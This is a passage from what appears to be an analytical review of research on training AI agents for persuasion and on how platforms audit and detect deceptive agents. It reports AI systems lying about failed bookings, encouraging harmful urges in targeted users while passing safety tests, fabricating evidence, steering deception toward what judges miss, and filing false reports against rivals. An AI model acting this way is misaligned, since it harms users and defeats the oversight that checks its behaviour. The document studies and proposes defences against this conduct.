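*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this second reward. Its models played prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court and tried to raise a simulated juror's probability of convicting. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 earned a reward of 0.8, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

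The formulas look different, but y and x can turn out to be the same thing.

| Job | Result a developer could reward | Influence a developer could reward | Are they separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table | The restaurant has a table for four at eight in its book | The user is pleased with the agent | Yes |
| Haggling over a chair | The chair sells for $80 | The seller becomes willing to take less | Only on paper |
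| Calming an angry customer | The company has refunded a wrong charge | The customer is less angry | Yes, if the task is to fix the problem |
| Winning a forum argument | Readers now oppose the school closure | Readers now oppose the school closure | No |

The proposal works best for booking a table, because telling the user a comforting lie doesn't create a reservation. The agent could still get the table by deceiving the restaurant, for example by falsely saying that it is for a wedding anniversary.

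A negotiated price depends on the seller's agreement, even though it looks like a task outcome. An agent that invents a rival offer of $75 earns the same reward as one that points out a cracked leg, if both get the same price. In the terms Carroll and colleagues use for incentives, the path from the agent's words to its reward still runs through the seller's mind. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) cites earlier research in which manipulative tactics were effective in negotiations between models. According to Wei and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 also adopted misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated business.

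A developer training an agent to handle an angry customer can reward it for reducing the customer's anger or for issuing the refund. If the reward is for reduced anger, a false promise of a refund gets the same reward as a real one, at least until the customer checks their bank statement. Rewarding the refund itself removes the incentive to make false promises, although the agent may then handle the refund correctly but be curt with the customer.

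In the forum argument, a developer cannot reward task success instead of influence, because the task is to change readers' minds. The developer could reward something else, such as answering neighbours' questions with correct figures, but a campaign group that wants to win has no reason to use an agent trained that way.

Researchers measure social competence partly through persuasion tasks. Yu and colleagues list persuasion as one of four core types of social task, along with negotiation, collaboration and accommodation. Wang and colleagues' goal-completion reward is task-based in form, but when a SOTOPIA character's goal is to persuade a friend, it rewards influence.

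None of the scoring prompts scores honesty as such or penalises emotional persuasion. Under one prompt, a judge predicts how each strategy would turn out and deducts points for side effects, such as breaking social rules or damaging a relationship. The judge also deducts points if the agent leaks its own intentions. That is sensible in haggling, where a buyer who reveals a maximum price will probably pay it, but it trains the opposite of intent disclosure. The sample strategies include making a nervous spelling contestant "feel competent and motivated" and ensuring that a friend who is trying to reconnect "feels appreciated". These aims are kind, but the reward would not distinguish them from less kind aims about people's feelings.

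### What agents learn from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the agent tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the agent told them about the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the reward had been based on the airline's records, the agent would have received none for these responses.

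In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them to act on the urge. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say) often showed little or no change. A developer who looked only at these tests and average satisfaction would have thought that training had gone well.

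Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many real users would do so.

### Moloch's Bargain

Companies usually care more about sales or votes than thumbs up, and these look more like task success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for sales or votes. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles.

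For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people, each with a short biography, who gave their thoughts and picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that the majority chose and the reasoning behind it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each simulated person's thoughts.

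El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per job. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content three times, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows results for the models trained with text feedback.

| Job and model | Gain in share of choices won (percentage points) | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
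| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts increased too, though it stayed below 2%. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular, so harm doesn't always rise with success.

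The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increases in harm are relative to low starting points. For example, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The "increase in sales" is a larger share of choices between two pitches. The simulated customer had to accept one of them, so total purchases did not rise.

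The sales and election figures also combine results from different versions. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama trained with the simpler method, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from training with text feedback, and it is weakly supported because it depends on one of three checks. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after that training. Qwen's social media result is much more reliable, with nearly identical rates in all three checks.

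GPT-4o checked for "disinformation" by looking for figures that were not in the source, so a true figure that the trained model had learned elsewhere would count. The examples do include real errors. An article said that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote 80. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

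El and Zou had told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts of the article. But the simulated audience judged only the competing messages, so a model was not penalized for inventing a detail that sounded attractive. On most measures, the training incentive outweighed the instruction in the prompt. El and Zou note that real users may know more and punish inventions.

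They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3% in relative terms. Disinformation about candidates did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The audience again chose the models more often. Training for popularity probably favours exaggeration and charged language, while the other harms seem to depend more on the audience.

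The researchers also asked 38 real people to choose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after text-feedback training. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the gain in appeal carried over to people, at least for this model and sales task. The test doesn't show whether the pitches they chose were the misleading ones.

### Rewarding influence directly

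The Old Bailey experiment rewarded a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for influencing a juror's belief. Against a sceptical juror, who began at a 0.1 probability of conviction, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 and the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six. The model used false information in almost all games against this juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one. Fabrication also increased in two settings where the model had received no training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

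Wei and colleagues then compared 42 strategies, adjusting for the strength of each case and differences between models and prompts. False information and misrepresenting the evidence were among the strategies most closely associated with larger shifts. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so honest methods were available, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

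The simulated juror may have made lying look more useful for persuading people than it is. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive to people. The trained prosecutors also learned lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seem more likely to persuade a language model than a human juror. The same Qwen model played the juror and audited the strategies, so any blind spots would affect both. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding influence trains a model to find whatever weaknesses its listener has, but weaker evidence about which weaknesses people have.

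Some of the fabrications were unintentional. Training led the models to invent more claims and made them worse at recognizing their inventions. When the researchers asked them whether their invented claims were true, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones.

Competition can have similar effects without any change to a model's parameters. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions along the way. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. A training reward that did not encourage deception would not have prevented this.

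### Training for warmth

A reward for sounding warm is partly a reward for influence, because warmth is meant to change how the user feels. Such a reward may also make models less accurate and more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found both effects after models were fine-tuned on chatbot conversations whose replies had been rewritten to sound like a trusted friend, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged.

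Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on the same kind of conversations with and without the warm rewriting, and the models trained without it often did as badly or worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model's score fell from 82% to 59% after warm training and to 55% after training on the original replies. Much of the decline evidently came from fine-tuning on data unlike the tests, regardless of the data's tone.

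Their own results on honesty, however, are less reassuring. In a second experiment, they used 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. One version was warm throughout, while the other matched its tone to the task, for example direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong and warm with users in distress. The MASK test then measured whether the models, under pressure, contradicted what they otherwise said they believed.

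| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After training with matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Warm training lowered honesty in all three models, and matched tone did better in each. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The matched version also taught the models to disagree with users, which may have helped more than the change of tone. The paper's title is overstated, but unconditional warmth still looks risky for honesty, even if it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

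Warmth and compliance can probably be separated. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that warmth training based on disagreeable personas made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of accuracy on general knowledge. For the clinic's booking assistant, this suggests teaching a kind manner separately and rewarding correct appointments rather than patients' ratings of how much the assistant seems to care.

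### Possible remedies

If some tasks unavoidably involve influence, a developer can try to control how the agent achieves it. One way is to score honesty separately, but adding that score to the goal score can still reward lying. Suppose a lie raises an agent's goal score from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers its honesty score from 1 to 0.5. The sum rises from 1.3 to 1.4, so training on it favours the lie. Wei and colleagues avoid this by defining aligned persuasion as shifting beliefs as far as possible while keeping an alignment score above a fixed minimum. A minimum of 0.8 would rule out the lie in this example, however much it increased persuasion.

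A judge can score honesty only if it can check the claims. The Old Bailey games make this fairly easy, since each has a fixed list of evidence and any evidence not on it is fabricated. A town forum has no such list, and a judge might not know whether a bus stops outside the new school. But it could reject any agent's claim to have children or a home on Mill Lane, since no agent has either. Wei and colleagues found that improving a model's ability to detect fabrications did not reliably make its persuasion more honest, presumably because a model can know that a claim is false and still earn a reward for making it.

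Penalising deception has given better results. In the Old Bailey experiments, combining penalties for misaligned strategies with guidance on acceptable ones and a few clean examples to imitate gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty, better than any single measure. The combination brought the small Qwen models to a balance comparable with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

But penalties apply only to what a judge notices, so training can favour deception that the judge misses. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking agent stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which the judge was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety examples also did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did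 improve the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the models had become safer.

Another remedy is to limit the means an agent may use. Instructions are the easiest limit to impose but apparently a weak one, judging by the sales pitches. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents bidding for contracts deceived by default, and that explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without helping it win. Limits in the surrounding software should be harder to evade. A booking program could show users the restaurant's own confirmation, so that they wouldn't have to rely on the agent's report. Haggling software could restrict the agent to making offers and quoting from an approved description. Such limits make the agent less flexible, though flexibility is the reason for using a language model. An agent can also mislead with true statements. In one of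 Williams and colleagues' settings, agents advising users who were unsure about something harmful, such as smoking, learned to leave out the bad consequences.

A developer could instead ask people later, when they know more, whether the conversation served them well, and reward the agent based on their answers. This addresses what Williams and colleagues call myopia, where people approve of an answer before its bad effects appear. A traveller who gives a thumbs up to a false booking confirmation would be unlikely to do so after arriving at the airport. The idea resembles Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but it uses real people and an ordinary delay instead of unlimited time and information.

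Delaying the question helps only if people learn the truth before they answer. A resident who still believes a month later that the false parent has a daughter will still approve of that parent's posts. Rewarding later opinions could even favour deeper manipulation, since the agent would earn more for creating false beliefs that last. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. The delayed question should therefore come with information that the agent doesn't control, such as a bank statement or an independent summary of the arguments.

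### Who is bound by the choice of reward

Anyone who retrains a model can choose a different reward from the developer's. Wang and colleagues have published their code and training data, so other researchers can check the work, but anyone can also replace the task score with a measure of influence. Retraining takes little computing power; one of El and Zou's training runs took one to two hours on a single graphics processor.

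A company has more control over how others fine-tune its models if the training can only happen on its own servers. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. OpenAI had no control over their work with Llama and Qwen, which they could run on their university's computers.

A campaign group can write a new goal into the instructions of a general-purpose model, or generate several drafts and use a separate reward model to pick the most persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so it may not need to retrain anything. Choosing the reward carefully can help the clinic's patients considerably, because their agent's operator wants them to be well served. It helps the residents of the town forum much less, because the people who would have to make that choice are the ones trying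 to influence them.

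## Auditing models, operators and accounts

The campaign group behind the false parent has no reason to label it or train it to be less persuasive, so someone else has to find it. Wang and colleagues call for auditing to prevent misuse, but they don't say who should audit what. An audit is a systematic check against stated rules by someone able to report failures. A description of an audit has to specify what is being audited, the standard it must meet, the evidence and the auditor.

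| Object | Example of a standard | Evidence | Usual auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It says that it is a machine when a user treats it as a person | Replies to test messages | Researchers or the developer |
| Operator | It doesn't use the model for covert campaigns | Instructions, outputs and account records | The company that hosts the model |
| Account | A person runs it, or it carries a label | Posts, timing, technical signals, proof of a live person | The platform or the forum's moderators |

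Passing one of these audits doesn't guarantee passing another. The model behind the false parent might identify itself as a machine in every test, because the deception comes from the group's instructions. The false parent's account could pass a check for a live person if a campaign worker completed it on her own phone.

### Testing a model's social behaviour

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, first wrote a standard, the Social AI Design Code, with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Its three principles are that a chatbot should be open and consistent about not being human, protect closeness between people, and not keep users talking longer than is good for them. The test covers nine requirements. For example, a model should not claim to have a body or a home, present itself as having feelings, flatter users unprompted or offer to replace human company.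 An informed adult can override these defaults, so the companion program that plays a sea captain at a user's request does not violate the standard.

The researchers drew their test messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used language models to find opening messages where ChatGPT's reply had broken a requirement. This left 322 real messages, and other models rewrote near-misses to produce 647 more. Three older models then answered all 969 messages. If at least one of them broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for that message, which gave 3,147 checks. For example, a message has two checks if one model responded with flattery and another claimed to have feelings. To be tested, a new model answers each message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the reply fails that message's checks.

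In May 2026, Huang and colleagues released the messages and the results for 22 models, and have since added four more models. The lowest failure rate fell from 27.2% of checks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 13.8% for xAI's Grok 4.7, released in September. xAI's earlier Grok 3 had the highest rate, 67.3%. The open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

Models improved least at disclosing their identity. Together, the 26 models failed 63% of the checks on this, and even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse on disclosure than its predecessor, which a developer who watched only its slightly better overall rate would have missed. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed the failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of all checks without extended thinking and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it.

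Every check comes from a message that had already caused at least one model to fail, so these percentages are not the rates at which models misbehave in ordinary conversation. The test is good for comparing models, or one release with the next, but it can't be used to estimate how often a clinic's patients will meet a given problem.

A smaller doubt is whether the rewritten messages resemble real ones. Seven people shown pairs of real and rewritten messages picked the real one only 29% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Unless the result is chance, the rewrites differ from real messages in some way that makes people think they are more human, though Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that the rewrites are natural. The difference has little effect on the comparison of models, since failure rates on the real and rewritten messages were closely correlated (0.92).

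The standard is open to argument. An assistant that tells a nervous patient "we all worry before an appointment" fails the requirement on pronouns because "we" implies that it is human, though the remark seems harmless. An assistant that says it has been worrying about the patient is closer to the danger in the clinic example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation marks a behaviour linked to risk rather than a demonstrated harm, and that lawyers involved in cases against AI companies provided some of the input to the code.

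### What a single reply leaves out

A patient's trust in a booking assistant can build up over many harmless exchanges. Huang and colleagues therefore added 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. They have kept these conversations secret so that developers can't train on them. Grok 4.7 again did best, which suggests that its progress was not limited to the published messages. But it failed at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the single messages. Part of the increase is due to the model having more chances to fail when it replies more than once.

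Some models did much worse in this longer test. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on single replies but 11th and 14th among the 16 models tested on conversations, mainly because they used flattery and artificially human speech far more often there. A clinic that chose its model based on the single-reply results could have been misled.

Even the longer test cannot show whether a model changes a user. At each turn, the model receives the original conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies, and writes one new reply. The user's next message still responds to what ChatGPT wrote, so the test cannot detect whether the model's own warmth would have led that user to confide more. Researchers would need people to talk with the model for weeks to find out.

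Huang and colleagues compare their work with two tests of related behaviour, ELEPHANT, which measures sycophancy, and DarkBench, which looks for "dark patterns" (designs that steer users against their interests) but relies on synthetic prompts. Such tests can find flattery and other ways of exploiting weaknesses in judgement, but they are much less suited to finding manipulation that works by hiding its purpose, because the purpose is usually in the operator's instructions and not in the model. They can also miss a model that behaves badly towards only a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues described earlier, a therapy chatbot gave harmful advice to a vulnerable 2% of users while its results on standard tests barely changed. An audit for manipulation should therefore include simulated users with different weaknesses and report results for the worst-treated group separately.

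### What AI companies can see

Forum readers see only an agent's posts, but the company that hosts the model also receives the persona and the goal. If a campaign group asks for ten worried parents who must never mention the campaign, the request is evidence of deception. An audit of such requests uses the company's usage policy as its standard. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Posting as the ten parents would meet this definition even if every figure in the posts was correct.

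Investigators look for groups of related accounts and for links between their output and what appears elsewhere online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, connects one cluster of ChatGPT users to a network of social media accounts that were probably fake. Usage records can also expose an operation whose public material is mostly human work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operators appeared to control through an invented identity. Its local employees apparently did research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) notes that much of what the centre published seemed to be their own work, so software that detects machine-written text would have flagged little of it.

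Companies publish case studies that describe who was behind an operation, what they did with the model and how much effect it seems to have had. They don't publish what an outsider would need to judge the monitoring, such as how many accounts they examined, how many they banned by mistake or how many campaigns they later found they had missed. The company that does the monitoring also decides what the public learns about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity found, not typical misuse. Such reports are useful to other investigators but are a poor guide to how common covert campaigns are.

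When companies share information, they can see some of what each would miss alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed was the work of an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Together, the two companies could trace the actor, but the case is also evidence that losing access to one company's models had not stopped the campaigning.

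An operator who runs an open model on its own computers leaves no usage records with any AI company. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen actors switch to such models after its safeguards caused them too much trouble, and the government of Mali eventually ran its surveillance platform locally with other models. Those cases concern surveillance, but a campaign group could do the same, and posting about class sizes doesn't require the best model. Monitoring by AI companies probably works best against operators who want the strongest models or lack the skill to run their own. One drawback is that finding the dishonest customers means analysing everybody else's messages too, including those of the clinic's patients.

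### Identifying agents and opening platform data

Websites would find it easier to deal with honest agents if those agents identified themselves in a way that others couldn't fake, which digital signatures make possible. The company behind an agent signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows whose software sent the request. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) observed in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already sends signed requests.

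A fuller identifier would also distinguish one operator's agent from another's. If a signed agent told a moderator a false story, the moderator could report the identifier to the hosting company. The company could then look up the operator's instructions and connect them to the account's behavior, without telling the forum who the operator is. But a deceiver can leave the signature out. A missing signature is not evidence of deception unless nearly every legitimate agent signs, and even then the unsigned visitor may be a person.

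Platforms know much more about suspicious accounts than outside researchers do. The public can read posts, but only the platform can see login records, deleted material and the accounts it has quietly hidden. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The rule does not cover small sites such as a town forum.

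In the r/ChangeMyView case, Jaidka and Ahmed could analyse the agents' comments only because Reddit authorised the moderators to release an archive of them. The archive didn't identify the condition behind each comment, which left important questions unanswered. Wider access would also expose real members' messages and habits, so researchers should work with such data under supervision, or send questions to the platform and receive only totals.

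### Detecting an agent's account

Platforms use behavioural and technical evidence to find agents. Behavioural evidence includes when accounts post, how fast they reply and which other accounts they support. The accounts in the cryptocurrency botnet that Yang and Menczer studied supported one another, but the researchers first found them because some had posted the phrase "as an AI language model". Technical evidence comes from the connection and the browser, whose many small settings together form a "fingerprint".

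Fayolle and colleagues tested technical detection by setting up websites and sending six kinds of web agent to them, along with older automated tools and people using ordinary browsers. Some agents got past every defence on the sites, including puzzles meant to keep bots out, but all the agents left traces. A program trained on signals from the network address, the encrypted connection and the browser classified the visits with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 59.6% using network addresses alone. Modes designed to hide an agent often made it easier to spot, because they created combinations of settings that real browsers seldom have.

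A large platform shouldn't expect to reach 99.3%. The study had only 1,383 visits, and the human ones came from two laptops running Linux, while a platform's users have many thousands of different devices. The researchers also trained and tested their program on visits from the same agents, so the figure doesn't show how well it would recognise a new agent. Above all, a fingerprint identifies the software that visits a site, so it would miss a campaign worker who copies the false parent's posts from another window and pastes them into an ordinary browser by hand. Some web agents also do legitimate work, such as booking a train ticket for the person who sent them.

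Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents if agents are rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, 2% of which are agents, and its detector flags 90% of agents and 5% of people. It would flag 18,000 agents and 49,000 people.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| People | 980,000 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged accounts, or 27%, are agents. Catching every agent would raise this share only to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%, so a platform that wants to treat its members fairly should reduce false alarms first. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) reported X's July purge, but the total does not show how many of the accounts belonged to people.

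The same detector would do much better in the school thread. If ten of the 40 participants are agents, it should catch nine of them and wrongly flag one or two of the 30 residents, so about 86% of flagged accounts would be agents. But the moderators can't know in advance whether ten of the participants are agents or all 40 are residents.

Reports from other members also provide evidence, but deceivers can misuse them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated groups of language-model agents, half of them badly behaved, that competed for rewards and could report one another for breaking rules. When any report led to immediate removal, agents trained on bad medical advice and insecure code filed false reports against rule-abiding competitors, although they had not been taught to do so. In two of the three simulations, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad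 ones. The best alternative in the study tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and imposed growing penalties for false ones. It halved wrongful removals while catching as many bad agents.

No people took part in these simulations, and another model judged who had broken a rule. But the ten "parents" could use the same tactic by all reporting that a resident who supports the closure is a bot. A moderator who relied on the number of reports would then be misled in the same way as a councillor who counted objections.

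### Proving that a person is present

X has added a second step for accounts whose activity looks automated, asking the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). It also plans to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera. A liveness check is meant to establish that a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present and not, for instance, to a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*).

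Asking only suspicious accounts to prove they are human spares most users the check and makes false alarms less harmful, because people who are wrongly flagged can pass it. In the example above, suppose that 95% of the 49,000 wrongly flagged people pass, and that operators manage to pass for half of the 18,000 flagged agents. The platform would then remove 9,000 agents and 2,450 people, so 79% of removals would be correct. But 11,000 of the original 20,000 agents would remain, including 9,000 that the check had wrongly confirmed as human.

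Facebook offers users a verification badge that relies on selfies, in response to scammers who use generative AI (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*). In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) welcome a free badge but think it falls short of what users should have. Users can't tell how reliable a badge is without objective standards for how robust such schemes must be. Babbs and Stewardson want Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to set these standards.

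Personhood credentials, a more ambitious proposal, are meant to prove that someone is a person without revealing who. In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts a signed credential on her phone. When she joins a forum, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for her on that forum but different on every other site. The forum can therefore refuse her a second account without learning her name, and it can't use the code to find her accounts on other sites.

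| Check | What it establishes if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detection | The account acts like known agents or coordinated accounts | Whether a busy or unusual person runs it |
| Fingerprint | Certain software visited the site | Who wrote the text, and why |
| Agent signature | A named company's agent sent the request | Whether its statements are true |
| Liveness check | A living person was present at that moment | Whether she runs other accounts or writes the posts |
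| Personhood credential | The holder has only one account on the site | Whether she writes the posts |

A verified person can still post text written by an agent. The campaign worker could verify the false parent's account with her own face and have the agent write every post. Verification might even help her, because readers may take the badge as evidence for the account's claims about the daughter and the ring road.

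### Privacy, anonymity and exclusion

Credentials are most useful against large numbers of accounts. Suppose people would lend their credentials to a campaign for €50 each. The campaign worker already has one and needs nine more for the ten "parents". These would cost €450, which is little to a group that values the deception at €10,000. Someone sending 90,000 fake responses to a government consultation would have to pay €4.5 million and keep 90,000 people quiet.

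Account checks mainly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A selfie video gives a platform an image of the user's face. A fingerprint check on the phone reveals less, but the platform can't tell whether the same worker has passed it for ten accounts. Credentials limit each person to one account without revealing her name to the platform. However, the issuer knows who has applied, and a careless or hostile issuer could misuse that list or refuse people it dislikes. Any of these checks may shut out people who have no suitable phone or identity papers, or whose disability makes a camera test difficult.

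Anonymity also protects some of the most valuable contributions to a forum. A survivor of abuse may be willing to describe it under an invented username but not after a face scan, even if the site promises to delete the video. Making the check voluntary only partly helps, because readers may start treating everyone without a badge as a probable machine. In Britain, the Online Safety Act provides for a filter that lets adults screen out unverified users of the largest services, which would hide the survivor's posts along with those of some agents.

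Whether verification is worthwhile depends on whether the number of people holding a view matters. A petition or consultation that reports this number has good reason to require one response per person, with an alternative for those who can't use the technology. In an open discussion, what people write should matter more, and the harm of losing anonymous members is likely to outweigh the benefit of a check that a single cooperative person can defeat. For the school closure, the council could let anyone argue on the forum and verify addresses only when it formally counts objections.

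### Auditing how agents gain credibility

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that requiring disclosure is not enough, and that independent auditors should also examine how AI systems establish credibility. Their concern is well founded, because a labelled agent can still make a weak argument seem credible by citing a study that doesn't exist, and a check on the account would not detect the false citation.

But the two researchers only describe a direction for auditing, without building or testing an audit. Their labels record that a comment refers to an outside source, not whether the source is real or supports the claim. An honest agent that quotes the bus timetable and a dishonest one that invents a safety report would get the same label. It is also unclear which cues an auditor should worry about. The researchers' summary puts confirmation bias first among the biases the comments encouraged, but the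 model that labelled the comments found it in 24.4% of them, less often than four of the other seven biases. A high count also isn't misconduct by itself.

A much narrower standard could be workable, under which an agent should not claim a life it hasn't had, and any source it cites should exist and support the claim. Auditors could test a model before release by giving it old forum threads, telling it to persuade and counting the children, jobs and illnesses it invents. The 42.9% of archived comments that claimed an identity would have failed, whatever they argued. AI companies could run the same check on the output of agents that their customers operate in public. The rule on invented lives is of little use for judging an unlabelled account, however, because a moderator who doesn't know whether the writer is an agent can't tell whether the daughter in a comment exists.

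### Whether audits reduce harm

Nobody appears to have shown in a controlled trial that any of these audits reduces deception or harm. Failure rates on EUDAIMONIA have fallen, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether users of the newer models are better off, and developers may have made the improvements for other reasons. OpenAI and X can count the accounts they have removed, but can't easily tell how many operators came back with new accounts or different models. Ye and Steinhardt compared enforcement methods directly, but only in simulations.

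The strongest practical example is the British health department's consultation on vaping. The department excluded the responses it attributed to bots, which kept them from swamping the valid answers. It had a defined set of responses to check, a reason to want an accurate count and the power to act on what it found, but the public has to trust that it discarded no real people's responses.

A platform could produce better evidence by introducing a check in randomly chosen communities before others. With the communities' prior consent, moderators or researchers could plant a known number of harmless, pre-approved test accounts in both groups and compare how many remain active. They should also count how many genuine members fail the check, stop posting or leave, since a platform's total of removed bots would not show those losses.
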